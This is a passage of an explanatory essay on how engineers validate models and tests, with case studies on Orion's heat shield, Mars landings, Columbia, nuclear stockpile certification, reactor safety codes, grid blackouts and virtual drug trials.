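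Avcoat cracked under milder heating than it had survived in testing, although engineers often assume that a part that survives the harshest test will survive anything milder. According to NASA, the strong heating in the tests quickly produced a permeable char, which let the gas out. In the real skip, the heating eased off between the two dips into the atmosphere. The char formed more slowly, but the hot material underneath kept producing gas, which could not escape. The pressure rose until the char cracked.

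A crude calculation shows how less heat can do more damage. The pressure in the material is roughly proportional to how fast gas forms, *G*, divided by how easily it escapes, *K*. If gentler heating halves *G* but reduces *K* to a tenth (both numbers are made up), the pressure becomes 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 times as high. Engineers would not discover this by repeating tests at high heating rates.

NASA worked out the cause from the damaged shield and new tests. Engineers cut about 200 samples from the shield and used its sensor data to reconstruct the flight conditions. They ran 121 tests in eight campaigns, some with lasers and some with an arc jet, which heats gas with an electric arc and blows it over a sample. NASA had upgraded an arc jet at its Ames Research Center to reproduce the gentler heating of the real flight, and Avcoat tested there cracked as it had on the way back from the Moon.

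The best clue was that the permeable parts of the shield had not cracked. About 6% of the surface, according to Wattles, was Avcoat that happened to be permeable from the start. It had gone through the same flight as the impermeable Avcoat, so comparing the two was close to a controlled experiment. An independent review team agreed with NASA about the cause.

In The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024), the NASA official Amit Kshatriya blamed a chain of small errors for the failure to predict the damage. Avcoat's formulation had changed since Apollo, the blocks had a different shape, and some knowledge of how to make the material had been lost. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher, writes in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026) that a sample cracked and shed pieces in an arc jet in 2019, and that the programme dismissed the result. His source is a review report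 that NASA has released only with heavy redactions. If he is right, testing over the wrong range was only part of the problem, because engineers had also seen the failure and not followed it up.

Artemis I exposed a second gap of the same kind at the launch pad. NASA had concentrated its acoustic tests on frequencies above 150 hertz and recorded nothing below 20 hertz. For low frequencies, it relied mainly on Space Shuttle data. At launch, vibrations between 6 and 8 hertz shook open the cabinets that held the launch tower's electrical equipment, and corrosive exhaust got in. NASA OIG put the cost of repairing all the launch damage at more than $26 million, about five times what NASA had set aside.

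### Flying a crew behind the same shield

NASA could change either the material or the conditions it would meet. By the time engineers understood the problem, the capsule for Artemis II already had its shield, and replacing it might have taken another year or more. The shield was also less permeable than its predecessor, and permeability was the property that now mattered. It had no permeable areas at all, because NASA had made the Avcoat less permeable to make the bonds between shield and capsule easier to test (Krishna 2026, *Artemis II's last test*).

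In December 2024, NASA decided to keep Orion's heat shield and change the capsule's path. It limited the distance Orion could fly through the atmosphere to 1,775 nautical miles (3,287 kilometres). The capsule would rise only slightly between its two periods of heating and, according to Marín, would be exposed to high temperatures for 13 minutes instead of 20. The change eliminated about half of each launch window and left the capsule less room to steer away from bad weather. Before NASA made its choice, the auditor had warned that a new path could make the char loss worse or introduce new failures.

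The new plan brought the heating closer to conditions NASA understood. NASA had data from old tests at high heating rates, and from Artemis I and later tests at lower ones. The rates on the new path probably lay between the two, which would make the prediction an interpolation. But that applies only to the heating rate, because nobody had flown a full-size shield of completely impermeable blocks on any path.

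#### Camarda's objections

Camarda publicly attacked the decision, calling it "playing Russian roulette" (Fortune, 2026). His most specific criticism is of the Crack Indication Tool, a program NASA's investigators used to estimate when Avcoat would start to crack on different paths. He says they calibrated it on flat samples 4 to 6 inches wide. The real shield is curved and 33 to 50 times as wide, and it must also withstand air pressure, vibration and noise, none of which the tool includes.

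He also argues that the tool only estimates when a crack will start, and a crack that stays small may be harmless. The danger comes when cracks grow and join until a piece breaks off, which the tool cannot predict. A crack also changes how gas escapes, which changes the pressure, which in turn affects how the crack grows. Running the tool thousands of times with slightly different inputs would not reveal this model discrepancy, because every run would lack the same physics.

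Camarda's third objection was to NASA's explanation of the damage. He cited a chart by NASA's engineering safety centre in which about 40–45% of the medium and large pieces came off during the first period of heating, before the skip. He therefore predicted that a new path would do little to prevent spallation.

#### NASA's reply

NASA's defenders conceded much of this. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut, served on the independent review team and had serious doubts until a meeting at NASA headquarters in January 2026. He told Wattles that the tool could not predict crack growth, but he was persuaded because its results agreed with laboratory tests and it reproduced the conditions in which Artemis I's heat shield had cracked. Reproducing those conditions is good evidence, but it was not a blind test, because the investigators already knew what had happened on Artemis I.

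NASA also asked what would happen if an entire block of Avcoat came off. Engineers could at least test this, whereas nobody could predict the cracks. NASA's analysis found that the composite structure underneath would hold and the crew would survive, and in tests the structure had briefly withstood re-entry temperatures. Camarda thought this argument was a sign of desperation. The structure was not designed as a backup, and a torch test in a laboratory is very different from re-entry at 25,000 miles per hour with a hole in the shield.

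As an alternative, Camarda wanted a model that would calculate the heating, gas, pressure and cracking together. A retired NASA researcher had built one, but Camarda concedes that it could not predict spallation either. Material models for Avcoat were still incomplete in more basic ways. *arcjetCV* (2024) reported that recent tests indicated a "critical need" for models that could handle Avcoat's swelling and shrinking. So NASA had no better simulation ready to use. Its realistic alternatives were a new shield or another flight without a crew, and both meant delay. NASA also pointed out that a new manufacturing process for the blocks would bring its own uncertainty.

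### What one successful flight proves

Artemis II splashed down on 10 April 2026 with its four astronauts safe. On 15 October, NASA (2026) published its analysis of the heat shield. Engineers had found 9 spots of char loss, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and NASA said the shorter path had reduced cracking and char loss by a factor of ten. It also said the shield had performed in line with its predictions.

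This is strong evidence that the path matters. The Artemis II shield was less permeable than the first one, so on the same path it should have done at least as badly. If the new path had made little difference, as Camarda expected, the engineers should have found roughly 100 spots. His prediction was wrong, but his observation about the first period of heating may still be correct, since NASA changed the whole path and not only the skip.

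We can learn much less from the result about how likely the shield was to fail. Before the flight, the materials expert Ed Pope put the risk of a fatal failure at somewhere between one in five and one in fifty, in Scientific American's *NASA’s Artemis II moon mission engulfed by debate*. If someone thought those two figures equally likely, a safe return should raise her confidence in the lower one only from 50% to about 55%, because the crew would have had an 80% chance of returning safely even at the higher risk, compared with 98% at the lower.

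So the count of damaged spots is far more informative than the crew's survival. A safe return is a single yes-or-no result, and both sides, including Camarda, had thought it likely. Char loss could have occurred in anywhere from zero to well over a hundred places, and the two sides expected different amounts.

Even the count does not validate the crack tool for what it cannot calculate. Howard Hu, who manages Orion, said before the flight that there might be some char loss, but less than on Artemis I. He was right about the direction, but many models would have predicted the same. A harder test would be to predict where and when pieces would come off and how large they would be. NASA has scanned the shield's surface with lasers to compare its wear with the predictions. It is still cutting samples and taking X-rays, which could reveal cracks that never reached the surface.

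The result also does not automatically apply to later missions. From Artemis III on, the heat shields will use more uniform and more permeable Avcoat. If NASA's explanation is correct, they should crack even less, but Artemis II did not test this new material.

Camarda told Wattles that his greatest fear was that a safe flight would convince NASA its decision-making was sound. Olivas, who supported the launch, shared the worry: "when we get lucky, sometimes we trade that for being good". Nine spots of damage are hard to explain by luck alone. But NASA had its explanation only because Artemis I had flown first, without a crew, and had returned in one piece for engineers to cut up. That live trial showed engineers what to test, and the ground tests then became good enough.

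### Curiosity: a landing nobody could rehearse

NASA had no such rehearsal for Curiosity, a rover weighing about 900 kilograms that landed on Mars in August 2012. The spacecraft had to slow down behind a heat shield, open a parachute at supersonic speed, and then drop away from the parachute on rockets. A hovering platform then lowered the rover to the ground on cables. Nobody could test the whole sequence on Earth, where gravity is 2.6 times as strong as on Mars and the air near the ground is many times denser.

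Engineers tested the parts of Curiosity's landing system separately. They opened a full-size parachute in a wind tunnel at far below supersonic speed, and relied on earlier flights and tests of similar parachutes for the supersonic part. They flew the landing radar on a helicopter and a fighter jet, and lowered a test rover on cables to check the touchdown. A computer simulation combined the parts, and engineers ran it thousands of times with different winds, air densities and equipment errors. Kornfeld, Prakash and colleagues describe the whole programme in *Verification and Validation of the Mars Science Laboratory/Curiosity Rover Entry, Descent, and Landing System* (2014).

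The heat shield is a strong example of this method. NASA first planned to use a material that had protected its earlier Mars landers. But Curiosity's capsule was larger and heavier, so the flow over it would be hotter and more turbulent and would drag harder on its surface. When engineers reproduced those conditions in arc jets, the material failed badly, and they had to replace it late in the project. Years of successful flights had not covered these conditions, and the engineers discovered the problem because they tested under the conditions they expected in flight.

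Curiosity landed about 2.4 kilometres from the centre of its target. Perseverance, a similar rover, used the same basic system in 2021 and also landed safely. Two landings cannot establish a low failure rate, but they show that engineers can combine separate tests into a trustworthy prediction. It helped that engineers had tested most parts of the system on Earth in conditions close to those on Mars, and that where conditions differed, they knew which quantity was different and by roughly how much.

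### Schiaparelli: a motion outside the simulations

The European Space Agency (ESA) tried to land a test craft called Schiaparelli on Mars in October 2016, but it crashed. ESA's inquiry report, *ExoMars 2016 – Schiaparelli Anomaly Inquiry* (2017), traced the crash to the moments after the parachute opened.

The craft swung much faster than the simulations had predicted, and a sensor that measured its rotation became saturated, meaning that it gave its maximum reading however fast the craft was turning. The saturation lasted about a second, far longer than the designers had allowed for. The software kept adding up the false readings to work out which way the craft was pointing. Its result was wrong by about 165 degrees, which put the craft nearly upside down.

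This did no harm until the radar began to measure the distance to the ground. To turn that distance into a height, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the craft's estimated tilt:

height = distance × cos(tilt)

The cosine of 165° is −0.97, so a radar distance of, say, 5 kilometres became a height of −4.8 kilometres. The software had no check for an impossible height, so it treated the craft as already landed, released the parachute and shut off the braking rockets after about three seconds. Schiaparelli fell more than three kilometres and hit the ground at roughly 540 kilometres per hour.

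After the crash, engineers reproduced the software's behaviour by feeding the faulty readings into a computer simulation, so the simulation was able to represent the failure. Before the flight, though, the parachute model had produced only gentle swinging, so the sensor had never stayed saturated for long and the software flaw had never appeared. More runs would not have helped, because they would have used the same range of motions, which was too narrow. The inquiry blamed the parachute model and the uncertainty engineers had assigned to it, as well as the handling of the saturated sensor and the lack of basic checks on the results.

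Engineers could have simulated swinging well past the predicted limit to see what failed. This precaution would have taken little effort, and engineers can take it without an accurate parachute model as long as they accept that theirs could be wrong.

### Crater: a model for small debris

About 80 seconds after the space shuttle *Columbia* launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the crew were in orbit, engineers tried to estimate the damage. One of their tools was Crater, a formula that predicted how deeply debris would cut into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. Earlier engineers had fitted it to the results of impact tests.

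The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that Crater had been validated for debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The first estimate of the foam's size was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that volume. At the same speed and density, the foam would carry 400 times the energy. Camarda gives the ratio as 6,000, but the board's figure of 400 comes directly from the two volumes.

Crater predicted a cut deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this because Crater had usually predicted too much damage in tests with small debris, and they assumed it would also do so outside the tested range. One of their slides for managers had a title about the test data indicating conservatism, but a note at the bottom said that the flight condition was "significantly outside of test database". They knew they had left the tested range but still presented the result as reassuring.

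The foam had hit the wing's leading edge, which was made of reinforced carbon rather than tiles. The engineers had another formula for this material, based on tests with ice, and they used their judgement to adapt it to foam. *Columbia* broke up on its way home and all seven astronauts died. Months later, the board had a similar piece of foam fired at a real leading-edge panel at about the speed of the original impact. It made a hole roughly 16 inches across.

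Camarda sees the Crack Indication Tool as another Crater, a simple formula that engineers trusted far beyond the small samples it was based on. The comparison is fair as far as the size of the samples goes. But the engineers assessing *Columbia* had no test at close to the right scale, whereas for Orion, NASA had a complete heat shield that had returned from the Moon, and some of its later tests used full-size blocks.

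Like Crater, NASA's analysis of the shuttle's bolt catchers went beyond its tested range. These devices were meant to trap pieces of the explosive bolts that released the booster rockets. According to the board's findings, as listed by Spaceflight Now, NASA certified the catchers on *Columbia* by extrapolating from tests of similar but not identical ones, and never tested the flight hardware itself. When the board had a few catchers tested, they fell short of the required safety margin.

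## Including every part that matters: nuclear systems and power grids

An engineer can check whether a flight lies within a model's tested range by comparing the planned conditions with the measured ones. Checking that a model includes every part that matters is harder, because she cannot look up a part that nobody has listed. Her chances of finding a missing part depend partly on the physics and partly on who built the system, who owns it and how much they will tell her.

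A nuclear warhead is comparatively easy to describe completely because one government designed it, built it and stores it. A nuclear reactor also has a single operator, but an accident can begin with an earthquake or flood outside the site. An electricity grid contains equipment belonging to thousands of companies and households, and the people who model the grid may never learn that one plant has changed its settings.

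### Warheads without explosions

The United States conducted its last explosive nuclear test on 23 September 1992. It had carried out 1,030 tests since 1945, according to *US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*, an article by the Russian state news agency TASS. *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2006 report by the US Government Accountability Office, explains that in those years confidence in the stockpile depended heavily on the judgement of designers who had worked on successful tests.

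The weapons laboratories now combine the old test records with new experiments and simulation. In a modern two-stage warhead, chemical explosive compresses the primary, which contains plutonium, and energy from the primary sets off the secondary. To study this compression, physicists implode a mock-up with another metal in place of the plutonium and X-ray it as it collapses. They also shock real plutonium in tunnels in Nevada, in arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Lasers in California briefly produce temperatures and pressures closer to those in an exploding weapon. Simulations link the steps, and physicists check the simulations against the old test records.

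Engineers also tested Curiosity's landing in pieces, but Curiosity did eventually land. The old records contain many successes, but designers rarely measured how close a weapon was to failing.

#### Margin divided by uncertainty

Since 2001 the laboratories have judged this evidence with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties. Goodwin and Juzaitis set it out in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* as a common approach for Livermore and Los Alamos, the two laboratories that design nuclear explosives. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, describes it using "gates", conditions the weapon must meet at successive stages. For each gate, physicists calculate the margin *M*, the amount by which expected performance exceeds the minimum, and divide it by the uncertainty *U*.

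Suppose a secondary needs at least 70 units of energy from its primary, and the models predict it will get 100. (All the numbers are invented.) The margin, *M*, is 30. The prediction could be wrong by 9 units and the minimum by 12. If those errors are independent, the combined uncertainty, *U*, is √(9² + 12²) = 15, so *M*/*U* is 2. If both errors could easily be unfavourable together, a cautious physicist would add them to get 21, and the ratio would drop to about 1.4.

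A ratio above 1 means that the margin is larger than the known uncertainty. The method accounts only for errors that someone has thought of. If an effect of ageing that no model includes has reduced the primary's energy by 20 units, the real margin is 10 and the real ratio is 0.67, but the assessment still gives 2.

A large energy margin gives some protection against other problems, since an extra 30 units would cover a loss of 20 whatever its cause. Designers of a proposed replacement warhead, which the United States never built, started from tested designs and increased the yield of the primary, the weapon's first stage. The National Academies concluded that this method could help to certify such a weapon without a nuclear test.

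#### The critics, and the argument in 2026

The directors of the three national security laboratories tell the Secretary of Energy in writing every year whether the nuclear stockpile is safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume testing. In a 2009 report, the National Academies called their method sound and valuable. But the National Academies also reported that a senior manager at Sandia, one of the three laboratories, had told the reviewers that quantifying uncertainty was still "a goal at this point, not a reality".

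Critics can add that the evidence is getting older. The laboratories replace ageing parts with new ones that may differ slightly, and most of the designers who learned from test explosions have retired. If their successors and their computer codes share a mistake, there will be no full test to expose it.

The best reply is that the laboratories can take real warheads apart and examine them. According to TASS, Brandon Williams, the head of the agency responsible, told senators in 2026 that it runs more than a thousand non-explosive tests on the stockpile every year. A single explosive test might reveal a gross omission in the model of one design, but it would provide little evidence about the other designs or about a fault that affects one warhead in fifty.

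The question became practical in October 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion, so it was unclear what the president wanted. In February 2026 a State Department official ruled out huge explosions in the atmosphere, according to Sputnik's *US to Return to Nuclear Tests on Equal Basis, Without Atmospheric Explosions* (2026). In March another official, Thomas DiNanno, told senators that there was still no decision on what a testing programme would look like, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out underground explosions, and he accused Russia and China of carrying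 out their own, which both deny.

DiNanno was arguing about rivals, not a fault in the models. In May the Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, testified that the laboratories had again certified the stockpile and that there was no technical need for an explosion, though the president might have other reasons for one. Experts quoted by Losey (2025) expected other countries to follow an American test with their own and use them to catch up. On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency Williams runs, set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

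### Reactors: a meltdown nobody can stage

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps must refill the vessel before the fuel overheats. US rules limit the metal tubes that hold the fuel to about 1,200°C. Nobody can break the main pipe of a commercial reactor to see whether the tubes stay below that limit, so engineers use computer codes to calculate how water, steam and heat move through the plant.

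Engineers checked those codes against smaller accidents they staged. The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho was a working reactor with roughly one-sixtieth the volume of a commercial plant. From 1978 to 1985, its operators repeatedly opened valves to imitate broken pipes while hundreds of instruments recorded the result. In early tests of a large break, the fuel stayed cooler than the codes had predicted because water briefly returned to the core. Some engineers suspected that the temperature sensors attached to the fuel rods had helped cool them. In the last experiment, the operators let the central fuel bundle overheat until part of it melted.

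A small reactor differs from a large one even when their proportions are the same. At one-sixtieth of the volume, its lengths are smaller by a factor of ∛60, or about 3.9, so each litre of water touches 3.9 times as much hot metal. Engineers therefore compare experiments of several sizes. German researchers built a full-size reactor vessel without nuclear fuel and injected steam into it to imitate the core. Emergency cooling water reached the bottom more easily than the small tests had suggested, because it could pour down one side while the steam escaped up the other. The small vessels had too little room for the two flows to separate.

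#### Fifty-nine runs

Regulators first handled the remaining uncertainty by requiring pessimistic assumptions. Since 1988, US rules have also allowed a "best-estimate plus uncertainty" analysis. The analyst uses the most realistic code available and assigns a range to each uncertain input, such as the heat left in the fuel or the rate at which water escapes. As in the stent example, the analyst then runs the code repeatedly with randomly drawn inputs and records the highest fuel temperature from each run.

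A reactor code can take a long time to run, so the number of repetitions matters. A formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks supplies the minimum. Let *T* be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. One random run has a 0.95 chance of staying below *T*, and *n* independent runs all stay below it with probability 0.95ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them exceeds *T* is therefore:

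1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 58 runs this is 0.949, and for 59 it is 0.951. So after 59 runs the analyst can be 95% confident that her highest result is above the 95th percentile. She needs no more runs for fifty uncertain inputs than for five, and she doesn't have to know the shape of the distribution. (The same arithmetic applies to a series of trials without a failure.)

The highest of 59 results varies considerably between sets, and on average it lies at about the 98th percentile. An analyst who finds this too pessimistic can use the second-highest result instead, but this requires 93 runs, and she must decide beforehand which result to use. If she produces two sets of 59 and keeps the lower maximum, her confidence falls to 0.951², or about 90%.

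#### What the runs leave out

Suppose the highest of the 59 temperatures is 1,050°C, well below the limit. The formula applies to results from the code, not to the reactor. If the code omits something that would make the fuel 200 degrees hotter, the real figure is 1,250°C, and more runs would not reveal the error. They would not have revealed the error in Orion's crack tool either. Only experiments such as those at LOFT could reveal it, and only if they include whatever the code omits.

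The runs also cover only the accidents somebody chose to simulate. On 11 March 2011 a huge earthquake struck off the coast of Japan, and the operating reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down as designed. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site. The plant's owner, TEPCO, had prepared for one of 5.7 metres. Seawater disabled nearly all the emergency generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

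The safety analysis for Fukushima Daiichi left out a tsunami large enough to knock out the plant's power and cooling. Better physics in the reactor codes would not have helped, because engineers already knew that fuel would melt if a plant lost both for long enough. TEPCO's own staff had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for further study of the assumptions and had not raised the defences by 2011. The Onagawa plant, which was closer to the earthquake, was hit by a wave of similar height and survived, largely because its builders had put it on higher ground.

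The flood also violated the usual assumption that backups fail independently. If two generators each have a 1% chance of failing when needed, and their failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. But if the same wave can flood both their basements, the chance of losing both is at least the chance of that wave. The people building a model therefore have to think of including the generators' locations as well as their reliability.

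### Power grids: known equations, unknown equipment

Engineers understand very well how electricity flows through a wire, but the equipment at the ends of the wires is harder to model. A solar panel, for instance, produces direct current, which an inverter converts into the alternating current of the grid. Software controls how the inverter responds to a disturbance and when it disconnects. To model the grid, planners need to know what that software will do, and they mostly rely on a model that the plant's owner submits.

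#### Solar plants that switched off

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the grid, has found that these models are often wrong. NERC's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021) describes how solar plants over a wide area of Texas suddenly cut their output after a disturbance on 9 May 2021. NERC had already investigated similar events in California. At one Texas plant, every inverter switched off for low grid frequency, although the frequency had stayed within bounds. The inverters had probably mismeasured it, according to NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Webinar* (2021). Another plant had kept too little data for investigators to find any cause.

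The same part of Texas lost solar power again in 2022. Some inverters had a protection that disconnects them when the timing of the grid's voltage jumps by more than 15 degrees of a cycle. It is meant to detect when a plant has been cut off from the rest of the grid, but an ordinary fault elsewhere can cause the same jump. NERC's *2022 Odessa Disturbance Webinar* reported that one manufacturer had left this protection on, against NERC's guidance, at the vast majority of its plants connected to the main North American grid.

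A faulty setting shared by many plants is much more dangerous than independent faults. If a grid has 100 solar plants of 10 megawatts (MW) each, and each has a 5% chance of tripping independently in a disturbance, the grid will usually lose between 10 and 90 MW. If all 100 have the same faulty setting, it may lose 1,000 MW at once, more than ten times what planners who assumed independence will have prepared for. The generators in the Fukushima basements were also vulnerable to failing together from a single cause.

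The consultancy TRC's *Insights from the Odessa II Power System Disturbance* lists the faults in the models of these plants. Some owners had submitted a standard library model that did not match their equipment. Others had entered the wrong parameters or left out protections, and nobody had checked the models.

NERC's *Level 3 Alert Essential Actions IBR Performance and Modeling* (2025) reports more than 15,000 MW of unexpected reductions in generation during major events since 2016. Planning studies had predicted none of these events, and NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards because the models were too incomplete. The Schiaparelli engineers, by contrast, had a simulation that could represent the crash once they gave it the right motion.

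In June 2024 NERC asked the owners of these plants for data about their models. So few replied by the September deadline that NERC extended it to November (NERC, 2025). *Inverter-Based Resource Model Quality Deficiencies*, published by the regional reliability body MRO, attributes many of the problems to a lack of ownership, accountability and technical rigour. Plant owners gain little from an accurate model, since its main users are planners at other companies.

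#### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout on the European system in over 20 years and the first ever caused by excessive voltage.

Voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work. Too much of it in one place raises the voltage there. Lightly loaded power lines produce reactive power, and generators can absorb it. Spain's large conventional plants had to adjust their absorption to the voltage. Wind and solar plants generally absorbed a fixed proportion of whatever they were generating. At a power factor of 0.98, the edge of the permitted range, that proportion is:

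√(1 − 0.98²) / 0.98 ≈ 0.20

If such plants reduce their output by 1,000 MW, they also absorb about 200 megavolt-amperes less reactive power, which raises the voltage even if it was already too high.

That morning the grid had begun to oscillate. Operators calmed the oscillations with agreed measures, including lower exports to France, but these left power lines more lightly loaded and so pushed the voltage up. The final sequence took about half a minute:

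| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 and 12:19 | Oscillations, which operators damp |
| 12:32 | Voltage begins to rise quickly |
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
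| 12:33:30 | Total blackout |

Many of the plants that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and caused more plants to disconnect. Operators had equipment called shunt reactors that could absorb more, but they had to connect it by hand, and only about 58% of its capacity was connected when the voltage began to rise.

#### Did the planning models foresee it?

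According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the European operators' calculations on the morning of Spain's April 2025 blackout showed that the grid was "N-1 secure", meaning it could survive the loss of any single element. The Spanish government's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025) also found that the grid had more than the recommended inertia, which slows changes in frequency, and ample reserves of power. These common safety measures guard against a shortage of power, but the danger that day was excess voltage.

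Planners had scheduled ten conventional plants specifically to control voltage in the middle of the day. One of these became unavailable the evening before. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, arranged a replacement only until 9:00, because it forecast adequate voltage after that. Earlier days with a similar set of plants in the area had passed without trouble. By 12:30, eleven large thermal plants with a duty to control voltage were running, fewer than on any other day that year. When the oscillations began, operators called for another plant, but the quickest one available needed an hour and a half to start.

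The forecast also depended on how those plants would behave. Red Eléctrica (2025) says its daily calculations always assume that every plant follows the voltage control rules. The Spanish government found that several thermal plants absorbed less reactive power than the operator expected, and some produced it, which made the problem worse. At one plant in the south, absorption had no visible relation to the voltage. Almost 22% of the 850 largest renewable, cogeneration and waste installations running at the time were outside their permitted range.

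Red Eléctrica blames the generators and says some plants disconnected while the voltage was still within legal limits. Strategic Energy's *"The blackout could have been prevented," states the latest aelėc report* (2025) describes a report commissioned by the generators' association that blames Red Eléctrica for keeping too little voltage control in reserve. Both sides have an interest in the answer. The European panel, led by experts from two countries that were not affected, found no single cause. It confirmed that some generators had not followed the requirements, but also found that the requirements did not specify how quickly a conventional plant should respond. Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, left little margin before plants began to disconnect.

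So a planner could have modelled every plant as meeting its requirements exactly and still have overestimated how well the plants would control a fast rise in voltage. Data on small generators were also incomplete. An inverter company reported that some units under 1 MW, such as rooftop panels, had switched off before the collapse, but ENTSO-E could only estimate how much power the grid lost as a result.

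Once engineers had the records, they could simulate the collapse, and *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) replicates it in a model. Red Eléctrica also used simulation to defend its decision to stop the direct-current link to France from adjusting its flow automatically. In its report, *Incidente 28 abril 2025 Informe del Operador del Sistema*, the simulated grid collapses with or without automatic adjustment. That may be right, but the company tested its own decision with its own model, and the reconstruction used evidence about the plants that its planners did not have on 27 April.

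### Getting the missing data

Some of that evidence existed days before the blackout. *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, by Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez, describes rapid, uncontrolled changes in voltage during the preceding week. On 22 April, excessive voltage disconnected industrial sites and railway equipment. According to testimony in Spain's Congress of Deputies, some plants that tripped that day tripped again in the first seconds of the blackout. If planners had obtained those plants' protection settings after the first incident, they could have added them to the model before the second.

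Such data is hard to get, partly because different companies own and run different parts of the system. Several dozen solar and wind plants with different owners may share one private network that connects them to the public grid. A separate company may run that network and hire another to maintain it. Some plant owners told the government's committee that they didn't know the voltage settings of the network they were connected to. Others had to hire consultants to extract their own records.

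Planners can deal with some of this uncertainty as the stent maker did, by replacing doubtful assumptions with unfavourable ones. They could assume that a tenth of the voltage-controlling plants will do nothing, and schedule more of them. But customers would pay for the extra plants every day, and planners would still need measurements to know whether a tenth was enough. EPRI, an electricity research institute, notes that such simulations depend on accurate models and on repeating the analysis promptly when conditions change. After the 2022 event in Texas, NERC (2022) recommended a comprehensive review of model quality and better checks when new plants connect. These are tasks for regulators and inspectors as much as for physicists, because an owner who has installed the wrong setting may not know until someone tests the plant.

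A weapons laboratory can order a warhead out of storage and open it, but the Spanish committee had to request information about the blackout and rely on voluntary cooperation. Some of that information had still not arrived when the committee finished its report. The committee also asked 67 companies and other bodies for permission to publish their data, and only one agreed without conditions.

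## Knowing the mechanism: virtual patients in drug and device trials

The third condition, that the modellers know what produces the outcome, is especially hard to meet in medicine. A grid planner who lacks a solar plant's settings can send someone to read them off the inverter. Medical researchers have nothing similar to consult, because nobody designed the human body and much of how it responds to drugs is still unknown. People also differ from one another far more than two stents from the same factory do. Researchers do run simulated trials on virtual patients, called *in silico* trials, but so far these have replaced animal tests much more often than tests on people.

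### How to build a virtual patient

Researchers start with equations for the relevant part of the body. *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development* (Balmus, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that vary widely in detail. The simplest treat an organ as a well-mixed container and run in seconds or minutes. A three-dimensional model of a heart can take hours on a powerful computer.

A very simple model of blood glucose shows the idea:

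d*G*/d*t* = *R* − (*a* + *SI*)*G*

Here *G* is the glucose level and *R* is the rate at which glucose enters the blood from food and the liver. The body removes glucose at a rate that depends partly on the amount of insulin, *I*, and how strongly the person responds to it, *S*. The constant *a* accounts for removal that needs no insulin. When the glucose level is steady, glucose enters the blood as fast as the body removes it, so *G* = *R* / (*a* + *SI*).

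As an invented example, suppose *R* is 2 milligrams per decilitre per minute, *a* is 0.01 and *I* is 10 units. A patient with *S* = 0.001 settles at 2 / 0.02 = 100, which is healthy. A patient with twice the sensitivity settles at 2 / 0.03 = 67 on the same insulin, which is dangerous if it keeps falling.

To create a population of virtual patients, researchers draw values such as *S* from a distribution based on measurements of real people. They have to draw the values jointly because many are related. Heavier people tend to need more insulin, so drawing weight and insulin dose separately could pair a heavy patient with an unrealistically small dose. Some virtual patients are entirely synthetic, while others combine a real person's anatomy, taken from a scan, with population values for everything else.

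The last step is to simulate the treatment. Many drugs disturb the heart's rhythm by blocking channels that carry charged particles into and out of its cells. In the simplest model, a drug at concentration *C* leaves this fraction of a channel's capacity working:

1 / (1 + *C*/IC₅₀)

A drug's IC₅₀, which a laboratory can measure in cells, is the concentration that blocks half of the current through an ion channel. At a third of that concentration, 75% of the current remains. Balmus and colleagues describe a 2017 study that applied this kind of calculation to 62 compounds in 1,213 virtual heart cells. The simulations were 89% accurate in predicting which compounds carried a risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, compared with 75% for experiments on rabbit hearts.

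### What the equations leave out

Heart rhythm is a favourable case for simulation, because physiologists have studied the heart's ion channels for decades and can measure a drug's effect on each one. But a drug can do what its designers intended and still harm the patient. In the late 1980s, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that reliably reduced irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. More than twice as many patients died on two of the drugs as on a placebo. A model that equated fewer irregular beats with fewer deaths would have wrongly predicted that both drugs would save lives.

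Large virtual populations can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Balmus and colleagues describe a hepatitis B model that its developers fitted to data from 386 patients. They generated 100,000 virtual patients from it, rejected about 12% as physiologically impossible, and ran a simulated trial on 32,000. The trial reproduced the link between patients' initial levels of a viral protein and their response to treatment, but not the size of the response. All 32,000 virtual patients rested on data from those 386 people, and adding more virtual patients would not have corrected the model, just as repeated runs of a reactor code do not correct the code.

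### Diabetes: replacing the animals

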